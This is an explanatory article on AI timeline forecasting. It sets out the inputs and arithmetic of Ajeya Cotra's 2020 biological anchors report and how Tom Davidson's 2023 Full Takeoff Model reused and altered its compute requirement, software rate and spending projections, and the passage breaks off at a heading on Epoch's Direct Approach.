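# How later AI timeline models reused the projections of the 2020 biological anchors report

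## The 2020 biological anchors report and its inputs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some threshold, such as matching human workers or transforming the economy. One family of forecasts treats computing power as the limiting factor. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system past the threshold, projects how much a developer could afford in each coming year, and finds the first year in which the developer could afford enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which forecasters usually call Bio Anchors. Cotra released it as a draft while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Several later models reused its structure, and some also reused its numbers.

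Researchers were using the brain's computing power to forecast machine intelligence long before 2020. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three worked from the number of operations per second that a brain performs. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra argued that such forecasts leave out the large amount of computation needed to find a program that behaves like a mind, which is what training a neural network does. Bio Anchors is mostly an attempt to estimate how much computation that search would take.

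Cotra set out to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She specified this as a tenfold speed-up of growth, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. The bar is lower than AGI because a system could speed up growth that much and still have gaps in its abilities. To estimate a cost, she pictured a single trained model with many copies running everywhere, and she used the year in which training it becomes affordable as a proxy for the year TAI arrives. She told Filan that TAI could arrive earlier than this proxy if a collection of specialized systems transforms the economy before any single model could, or later if a shortage of suitable training data delays developers after they can afford the computation.

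### Effective compute and the crossing date

The unit throughout is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks perform in enormous numbers. Cotra's compute requirement is the number of FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. What a developer can bring to the task depends on three factors, which *Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis of the compute side of the model, multiplies together:

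*E = S × P × A*

*S* is spending, the dollars a developer pays for the compute in its largest training run. *P* is price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in 2020 and would equal 4 if later algorithms reached the same performance with a quarter of the FLOP. The product *S × P* is physical compute, the number of operations the chips carry out. Multiplying by *A* gives effective compute, the amount that 2020 algorithms would need to reach the same performance. A run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP in a year when *A* is 10 counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

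Cotra used *A* to lower the requirement *R* a little each year instead of including *A* in what developers can buy. This gives the same date, because *S × P ≥ R ÷ A* and *S × P × A ≥ R* are the same inequality.

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the crossing date follows in a couple of lines. Measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year, and call the rate *g*. Starting from *E₀* today, effective compute after *t* years is *E₀* × 10^(*gt*). Setting that equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives

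*t* = (log₁₀ *R* − log₁₀ *E₀*) ÷ *g*

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so *g* is the sum of the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. A factor that doubles every *d* years adds 0.301 ÷ *d* OOM a year to *g*, where 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2.

Rough numbers from Bio Anchors illustrate the formula. Price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years contributes 0.12 OOM a year. If spending and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years, they contribute 0.15 apiece, and *g* is 0.42. The largest training run of 2019 by compute, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP. A requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, one of Cotra's central values, is 11.5 OOM higher. Closing that gap at 0.42 OOM a year takes about 27 years, from 2020 to 2047. If spending had instead hit a ceiling and grew only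 3% a year, its contribution would drop to 0.013, *g* would fall to 0.28, and closing the gap would take 40 years, until 2060. In Cotra's actual model, growth changes over time. Spending rises steeply at first and flattens later, and the other two factors eventually flatten as well.

If the requirement, in the top of the fraction, is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 1 ÷ *g*, which is two and a half to three and a half years with these numbers. An error in *g*, in the bottom, lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally.

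### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody in 2020 knew how to build TAI, so the computation needed to train it could not be measured. Cotra turned to the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the brain, because each synapse does roughly one operation when it fires and fires about once a second. Cotra set the figure for her transformative model ten times higher, at 10¹⁶. A model can be somewhat less capable than a person and still be transformative, which was a reason to choose a lower figure. But engineers tend to do worse than evolution at the same job, as a comparison of cameras with eyes suggests, and she judged this effect to be larger.

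That figure covers running the model. For the cost of training it, four of the six anchors use a formula that extrapolates from existing machine learning:

training FLOP = *F × H × K N^α*

*F* is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. *N* is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *K N^α* is the number of data points needed to train them. With *α* around 0.8, the amount of data needed grows a little more slowly than the model does. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before its performance can be judged. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, while a StarCraft player may have to wait until the match ends, and natural selection takes a generation. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and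 considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

In one example, Cotra applies the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She treats an hour of play as one data point and assumes 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model somewhere between a bee and a mouse. Training then takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, that is $200 million. She found it unsurprising that no one had paid this for a model that plays new video games.

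The anchors themselves are six different readings of what it took to "train" the brain:

- **Lifetime:** training takes as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, times a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children.
- **Short-horizon neural network:** training fills in a brain-scale network of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, with a horizon between one second and 17 minutes.
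- **Genome:** the model runs on as much computation as the brain-scale network but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, with a horizon of one to 32 years.
- **Medium-horizon neural network:** the brain-scale network again, with a horizon between 17 minutes and 1.7 weeks.
- **Long-horizon neural network:** the same network with a horizon between 1.7 weeks and 32 years.
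- **Evolution:** training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our line of ancestors performed since the first neurons, which Cotra put at 10²⁵ FLOP per second (a population of 10²¹ creatures, each about as powerful as a nematode worm) for 10¹⁶ seconds.

The table gives the median requirement under each anchor and the weight Cotra assigned to that anchor. The last two columns show her assumptions about algorithmic progress, which she set separately for each anchor.

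| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Total room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOM |
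| None of these | higher | 10% | – | – |

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra corrected them to reflect that TAI did not exist in 2020. AlphaStar's training run cost about $1 million, and if that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ on a sliding scale, and left higher ones unchanged. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

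Cotra set the weights by judgment, working mostly from the top down. She put 90% on the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, being enough, mainly because machine learning had already produced decent vision and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution used. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's amount or less, because that anchor extends current practice without assuming any shortcut. She had specific doubts about the lower anchors. She doubted the lifetime anchor because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. If the genome anchor were right, a model that picks up new video games the way people do should have cost only a few million dollars, yet no one had made one. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight because hours or days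 of feedback seemed enough to teach a model valuable work, and because developers have ways of breaking longer tasks into shorter ones.

The combined probability that the requirement lies below a given level is 5% of the probability under the lifetime anchor, plus 20% of the probability under the short-horizon anchor, and so on down the table. For the 10% of cases in which no anchor works, Cotra assumed that TAI does not arrive this century. The combined distribution spans about 22 OOM.

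Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she received was about the weights on the six anchors, and that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. They affect the middle of the forecast less than its early end. The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor holds 30%, so if the anchors did not overlap, the overall median would be exactly the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. They do overlap, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the model's estimates. Cotra also got similar medians when she weighted all six anchors equally and when she weighted only the three neural network anchors equally, but equal weights gave quite different probabilities of TAI within five or ten years.

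### Three projections of what developers can afford

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the projections of hardware, spending and algorithms. Those projections make up all of *g*.

For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years and that the improvement levels off by 2100 after six orders of magnitude, half of what the previous sixty years had brought. In an appendix she also built up an estimate from parts, with a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three further factors of 2 from longer product cycles and economies of scale. Together these give a 144-fold gain over about twenty years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. She called the estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation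 with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. Of the three projections, this one has fared well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, found that the FLOP per second a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. Price-performance doubled more slowly for the top processors of each period, every 2.95 years, and faster for the models that machine learning researchers typically use, every 2.07 years.

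According to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years. This growth ends when spending reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which is roughly $200 billion based on US GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. Cotra's precedents for the ceiling were the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, each of which took around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She doubled the share because she thought AI would be worth more, both economically and strategically. Two government megaprojects are weak evidence about a private industry, and the ceiling was more than five orders of magnitude above the roughly $1 million cost of AlphaStar, the most expensive run in any published paper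 at the time. But the forecast date is fairly insensitive to the ceiling, because doubling or halving it changes the effective compute available at the ceiling by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, about a year's growth.

The algorithmic projection had the weakest support. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra wrote that of the model's four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a single 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six open-source image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy that AlexNet, the breakthrough image-recognition network of 2012, had reached on the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures. The 2019 network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and the FLOP required fell by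 half every 16 months on the trend across all six networks.

Cotra had two other, less direct pieces of evidence. Commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems halved its solving time on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress in six domains suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisors. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail herself because it mostly predated deep learning.

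She then slowed the rate to a halving every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors and every three years or more for the others. She argued that ImageNet accuracy is a narrow, well-defined target that many researchers could optimize directly, whereas nobody can directly optimize the compute needed to train TAI because nobody has trained a TAI system. Progress there has to come through proxies and may require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction.

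There was a case for this adjustment, because all six of Hernandez and Brown's measurements concern a level of performance already reached in 2012. The compute needed to match an old achievement may fall at a different rate from the compute needed for a new one, and later measurements at the frontier of AI found much faster progress. In the worked example above, a 16-month halving time would raise the contribution of algorithmic efficiency from 0.15 to 0.23 OOM a year. The wait for 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would drop from 27 years to 23 while spending is climbing, and from 40 years to 32 if spending has already hit its ceiling.

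Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concluded that the model was overconfident, in a criticism that Astral Codex Ten also quotes. Cotra spread the requirement over some 22 OOM but entered the hardware and algorithmic rates as single fixed values. All the uncertainty in the output therefore comes from the requirement, although she had done the least research on *g*.

### The forecast and its unit

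According to Epoch AI's summary, the model with these inputs gives about an 8% chance that TAI arrives before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She also thought the model overstated the chance of a very early arrival, since regulation or another obstacle could intervene. She thought it understated the chance of a late arrival, since researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods by then.

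The figure for 2100 can be checked roughly by hand. A spending ceiling of $200 billion at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Eighty years of 3% growth raises the ceiling about tenfold, and hardware prices fall by 6 OOM, which gives about 2 × 10³⁵ physical FLOP in 2100. The median requirement under the long-horizon anchor has by then fallen to 10³⁴, which is affordable, while the median under the evolution anchor is still 10³⁶. So most of the probability under five of the six anchors falls within the century, but much of the probability under the evolution anchor does not.

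Every requirement in the table is the number of FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who replaces Cotra's requirement with a newer estimate, such as one based on the language models of 2023, therefore has to reset algorithmic efficiency to 1 in 2023. Otherwise three years of progress are counted twice, once in the lower requirement and once in *A*. With Cotra's two-year halving time, the error is a factor of 2.8, which shifts the crossing date by about one year. The error grows with the assumed speed of algorithmic progress.

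## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023)

Tom Davidson, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, built his Full Takeoff Model on top of Bio Anchors. While Cotra had asked when a developer could afford to train TAI, he wanted to estimate how quickly AI would go from having large economic effects to doing all the cognitive work people do. He called this interval takeoff and measured it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. Takeoff ends with AGI, so the model also forecasts when AGI will arrive.

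Open Philanthropy published Davidson's summary in 2023, and the much longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives his reasoning for each parameter. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations, and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where readers can change the inputs. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's framework with earlier economic models of automation.

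Davidson's model takes from Cotra's framework the formula for effective compute, *E = S × P × A*, and the rule that AGI arrives when the largest training run reaches the compute requirement. Davidson calls the algorithmic term *A* "software". His changes mostly concern what makes the three factors grow. Instead of following preset curves, as they do in Bio Anchors, the factors respond to how much people spend on research and how much of that research AI can do.

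| Input | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | What Davidson did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | Six anchors, median about 10³⁵ FLOP | The same distribution, 1 OOM higher, with less weight above the evolution anchor | Copied with two edits |
| Software | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | Past doubling time of about 2.5 years, which sets the return to software research | Copied into a new equation |
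| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | About five doublings for each doubling of cumulative research spending | Replaced |
| Spending on the largest run | Rises to 1% of US GDP, then grows 3% a year | Share of the world's chips rises to a cap, while global spending doubles every 3 years | Replaced |
| AI's own contribution to research | None | Grows as AI takes over research tasks | Added |

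### The requirement, with two edits

Davidson based the compute requirement for AGI on Cotra's best-guess distribution. He added one order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than TAI, which moved the median from about 10³⁵ to about 10³⁶ FLOP. He also cut the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The first change delays AGI, while the second brings it forward by moving six percentage points of probability into the range that developers might reach.

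Davidson kept everything else in the distribution, including the weights on the anchors, the horizon lengths and Cotra's correction for TAI not existing in 2020. The unit was still FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but Davidson defined the requirement a little more precisely, as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained AGI, given two to five years to experiment and design the training run.

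The inherited distribution plays a larger role in Davidson's model than in Cotra's. In Bio Anchors, the compute requirement for AGI only sets the date when available training compute reaches it. Davidson also used the requirement to determine when AI becomes good enough to help with research, because he set the requirement for each lower level of automation relative to the one for AGI.

### The effective FLOP gap

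Davidson counted down from the AGI training requirement by the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to that needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess for the gap was 4 orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. Among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, he ranked it second, after the AGI training requirement.

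The largest public training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP limits the gap to at most about 12 OOM. Davidson judged that even a run 300 times larger would not produce AI able to perform 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOM.

Evidence from language models suggested a gap of four or five OOM. GPT-3's training run used about 2.5 OOM more effective compute than GPT-2's, and Davidson's rough sense was that AI able to do 20% of language-based tasks would need about two more improvements of that size before it could do all of them. He also drew on Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how later GPT models would score on a set of benchmarks, in which scores pass 90% on the first benchmark four or five OOM before they do on the last.

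Evidence from brain size suggested a smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If that relationship held far beyond the data, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from performing few economic tasks to performing nearly all of them. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a tenfold larger model needs 2 OOM more. Davidson discounted this estimate because it puts intelligence on a single scale. AI systems are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so they could automate a fifth of the work long before the rest.

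Davidson borrowed another argument from Bio Anchors. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second horizons but needs month-long horizons for the others, the gap is more than 5 OOM, because a month is that much longer than ten seconds. He gave this argument a weight of only 2 out of 5 because he considered the concept of horizon length debatable. He also argued against a large gap on the grounds that handing over part of a job is hard in practice, since an organization has to rearrange its work around the AI. AI that can readily do a fifth of the economy's tasks may therefore not come much before AI that can do them all.

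With the best-guess values, AI can perform all cognitive tasks at 10³⁶ effective FLOP and 20% of them at 10³². The model sets the distance from about 1% to 20% at half the distance from 20% to 100%, in orders of magnitude, which puts the 1% mark near 10³⁰. Davidson thought the distance at the low end was probably longer, but he kept it short because a longer one, combined with a low requirement, would imply that the AI of 2022 could already do far more paid work than it did.

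If the compute requirement falls by one order of magnitude and the gap stays the same, the whole curve shifts down by one order of magnitude. Errors in Cotra's distribution therefore change the model's estimates of both when AI starts speeding up research and how much compute full automation requires.

### Hardware and spending

For price-performance, Davidson replaced Cotra's preset curve with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in the economics of research. In this model spending on research drives progress, and each further gain is harder to find than the last. Its core is one relationship:

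growth of output = *r* × growth of cumulative research spending

Here output is FLOP per dollar, and *r* is the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research spending doubles. Davidson used continuous growth rates, so a quantity growing at 28% a year doubles about every 2.5 years (0.69 ÷ 0.28).

Davidson estimated *r* by dividing past growth in price-performance by past growth in cumulative spending on semiconductor research, which gave 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The longer series relied on price figures from an appendix to Bio Anchors. For his central estimate he used Epoch AI's data on graphics processors from 2006 onward, when price-performance grew 28% a year and cumulative research spending grew 5.4%, giving an *r* of 5.2. The same data had already supported Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time, so Davidson's equation closely matches her curve for the recent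 past but gives different projections for the future.

Davidson's projection depends on an event he called "wake-up", when companies and governments realize how much advanced AI is worth and sharply raise their investment. He tied it to the share of tasks AI could readily automate, which his summary gives as 6% in one place and 3% in another. After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows 17% a year, a guess he based on American defense research after the Second World War, the research budgets of chip companies and similar cases. Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88% a year, a doubling every nine or ten months. Growth takes a long time to reach that rate because a jump in annual spending only slowly changes the total accumulated over decades. Cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

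Price-performance in Davidson's model doubles about every three years for the first years after wake-up, slightly slower than in Bio Anchors. Its growth speeds up later, until *r* declines toward zero as chips approach physical limits. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, also uses semi-endogenous growth in hardware and software research.

Davidson split spending on the largest training run into the world's total spending on compute and the share of the world's compute that goes into that run. He guessed that the total would double about every three years after wake-up, a growth rate of 22%. He reached that figure by averaging the midpoints of three ranges that he called weak evidence:

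- 15% to 30% from the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer,
- 20% to 30% from munitions production in wartime,
- 10% to 25% from the time it takes to build a chip factory.

The share can rise much faster because a developer can buy more of existing production without waiting for new factories. Davidson's central growth rate of about 75% a year would double the share roughly every year, although his summary also describes a tripling. Growth stops when the share reaches about 10% of the world's compute. In 2022 he saw room for the share to rise by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he expected 1 to 2 to remain in 2030.

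Davidson read Cotra's spending projection as doubling every 2.5 years up to 1% of US GDP, slightly slower than the two-year doubling in Epoch AI's summary of her report. On that reading, effective compute in Bio Anchors grows by 0.36 OOM a year until spending reaches that cap and by 0.26 afterward. Davidson's own figures, before counting any help from AI, were about 0.7 and then 0.4. He also set a higher cap, letting spending on one training run rise to about 1% of world GDP, though in his simulations AGI usually arrives before spending gets that high.

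The evidence for these spending numbers is thin, as Davidson acknowledged. He called his treatment of investment before and after wake-up "hacky" because he did not model the incentives of the companies that would do the spending. He used a similar method for research spending and described the parameter estimates in that part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

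### The copied software rate inside a new equation

Davidson modeled software with the same equation as hardware, with efficiency gains from better algorithms as the output and spending on AI research as the input. But his software projection still depends on Bio Anchors, because he estimated *r* using that report's rate of past software progress.

Davidson's raw measurement was the 16-month halving time from the ImageNet study that Cotra had used, which is growth of 52% a year. For the input, he used Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of research effort, which are based on counts of people who publish machine learning papers. In these estimates, research effort grows 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Dividing the ImageNet rate by the computer vision figure gives an *r* of about 2.5.

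Davidson then cut this to 1.25 because, like Cotra, he expected slower progress on AGI than on ImageNet. He wrote that he would "remain consistent with Bio Anchors", and described the resulting 2.5-year doubling time for past progress as conservative.

After wake-up, he expected software research spending to grow 25% a year instead of 20%. Multiplying by 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. The Bio Anchors figure was about 28%, or every 2.5 years. The agreement follows from the way he set up the estimate. Let *a* be the assumed past growth of software, *h* the past growth of research spending, and *n* its growth after wake-up. Then

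forecast growth = *r* × *n* = (*a* ÷ *h*) × *n* = *a* × (*n* ÷ *h*)

The ratio *n* ÷ *h* is 25 ÷ 20, so until AI starts to help, the forecast growth rate is 25% higher than the past rate. If the assumed past rate is half the true one, the forecast is half what the true rate would give. Without Cotra's discount, the same equation gives growth of about 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.1 years.

Davidson knew of evidence against the discount. Most measurements in specific areas of AI showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years. People he spoke to thought progress on language models had been faster than on ImageNet, and some new methods seemed to save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In a post accompanying the release, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he listed fast software progress in language models among his reasons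 for expecting AGI sooner than he had a few years earlier. He estimated that a more aggressive software assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years, and that setting *r* to 2.5 in particular would bring it forward by about three. Later researchers reran the model with newer measurements of these growth rates.

The choice between 1.25 and 2.5 for *r* also affects what happens once AI does all the software research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total research ever done. If *r* is 1, software doubles too, so there are now 2,000 researchers, but the next doubling requires twice as much work and also takes a year. If *r* is above 1, there are more than 2,000 researchers and the next doubling is quicker, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.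 The model starts only slightly above this threshold at 1.25 and well above it at 2.5, and *r* falls as software nears its limits. Davidson put the chance of such a temporary "software-only singularity" at about 65%.

### Research done by AI

AI contributes to research before it can do all of it. In the simplest version of Davidson's equation, the research input is

*I* = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute running AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has taken over. When *f* is 0, only people count. When *f* is 1, only compute does. In between, AI adds *f* times the growth rate of *C* to the growth of research input. If effective compute grows 100% a year, AI adds 25% a year by the time it does a quarter of the tasks, as much as Davidson expected from the growth of human software research.

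The full model makes the remaining human tasks more of a bottleneck. Davidson used a production function in which extra output on automated tasks only partly makes up for scarce output on the others. With his central value for the strength of that bottleneck, automating a fraction *f* of tasks multiplies output by between 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)³, depending on how many AIs are running. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 50% multiplies it by 2 to 8. Research also needs inputs other than human or AI thinking, so he reserved a fixed share of hardware research for physical equipment and of software research for compute to run experiments.

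Davidson assumed that research tasks would be somewhat easier to automate with AI than tasks in the wider economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research, which he guessed would make that research about 1.8 times as fast. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives it and about five years with AI's help.

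### The forecast and the ten-year shift

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. For each input, half the draws fell between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range for the return to software research was 0.8 to 5, and roughly a quarter of the draws were above 2.5, the value without Cotra's discount. Drawing the inputs at random partly answers Hobbhahn's complaint about the fixed growth rates in Bio Anchors.

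Davidson took the requirement directly from the edited Bio Anchors distribution. The model also included correlations, so that runs with a high requirement tended to have a wide gap, and runs with fast growth in one kind of AI spending tended to have fast growth in the others.

Some combinations of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which was false at the time. In those cases, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs until they no longer implied this. Davidson kept the requirement because Cotra's distribution already included a correction for the absence of TAI, and he wanted to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Redrawing the other inputs reduced the median effective FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 OOM.

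The model's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. Davidson gives the Bio Anchors median as 2053, close to Cotra's own 2052. In the model, full automation had a 10% chance of arriving before about 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2070. In more than 10% of runs, it did not happen by 2100. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, apparently from another version of the model.

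The compute requirement can explain little of the ten-year shift, since both forecasts use nearly the same distribution and Davidson's version sets the higher bar. In his comparison of the two models, Davidson estimated that AI systems short of AGI bring the forecast forward by about six years, because they speed up hardware and software research and raise GDP, and with it spending on compute. He attributed about two years to faster growth in the share of world GDP spent on a single training run. Other features of his model push AGI later, so these effects do not add up to the total.

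He also allowed developers to make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the trained model. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. If training AGI required 10³⁶ FLOP, developers would have enormous amounts of compute to run models long before they could train AGI. Including this tradeoff shortened the best-guess timeline by about five years.

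A second comparison fixes the requirement and uses best-guess values for the rest:

| Requirement for AGI with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (OOM) | Bio Anchors date for TAI | Full Takeoff Model date for full automation | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 |

The two date columns refer to different events. Davidson assumed that TAI needs a tenth of the compute that AGI does, so comparing dates for the same event would show a larger shift. At the growth rates he attributed to Bio Anchors, this tenfold difference would add three to four years to the shift.

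Raising the training requirement for AGI by six OOM delays the Bio Anchors date by 19 years and Davidson's by only 12. Part of the difference comes from faster growth in effective compute, which shortens the time needed to cross each OOM. More of it comes from the wider gap between the training requirements for AGI and for AI that can do 20% of tasks. When that gap is wide, useful AI arrives early and speeds up the remaining progress. With the AGI requirement held fixed, Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

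The same reasoning raised Davidson's probability of AGI by 2060. Even if AGI needs a very large training run, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably speeds up research may need a much smaller one. Either could prompt the investment and research needed to reach AGI. He thought that if AGI had not arrived by 2060, it would probably be because AGI needed a very large training run and these less capable systems needed one nearly as large.

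Davidson did not model the supply of data or the delays in putting AI to work, both of which could slow AI down, and he assumed that more compute and research bring steady improvement. He took the omitted delays as a reason to expect a somewhat longer takeoff than the simulations gave, but he also put more probability on a very fast takeoff because capabilities might jump suddenly.

### Changing the inherited requirement

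Davidson acknowledged that his median requirement was high compared with some other people's, so he ran the 10,000 simulations again with a distribution whose median was about 10³¹ FLOP. This is the level of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The results moved a long way:

| Share of simulations with full automation by this date | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
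|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude moved the median almost ten years earlier, as much as all of Davidson's changes to the growth side of Bio Anchors combined. It moved the late end of the forecast even more. The median takeoff time also fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. When Davidson tested how much each input affected takeoff speed, the requirement ranked first, the effective FLOP gap second and the return to software research fourth.

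Epoch AI describes the alternative distribution in terms of 2022 FLOP, whereas Davidson's summary refers to 2020 algorithms. The discrepancy matters little here, because two years of progress at the copied software rate is a factor of about 1.7, which shifts the date by roughly half a year.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario for the following five years using the Bio Anchors framework with a median requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. When Davidson released his model, Kokotajlo replaced its requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with that figure. He also restored the return to software research to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better, and narrowed the effective FLOP gap from 4 OOM to 2, since a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. With these inputs, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026,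 with runaway progress in mid-2028. Davidson's best guess for full automation had been 2044. Kokotajlo did not change the equations, and two of his three changes reversed choices that Davidson had carried over from Cotra.

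## Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) and a test with outside forecasters' inputs

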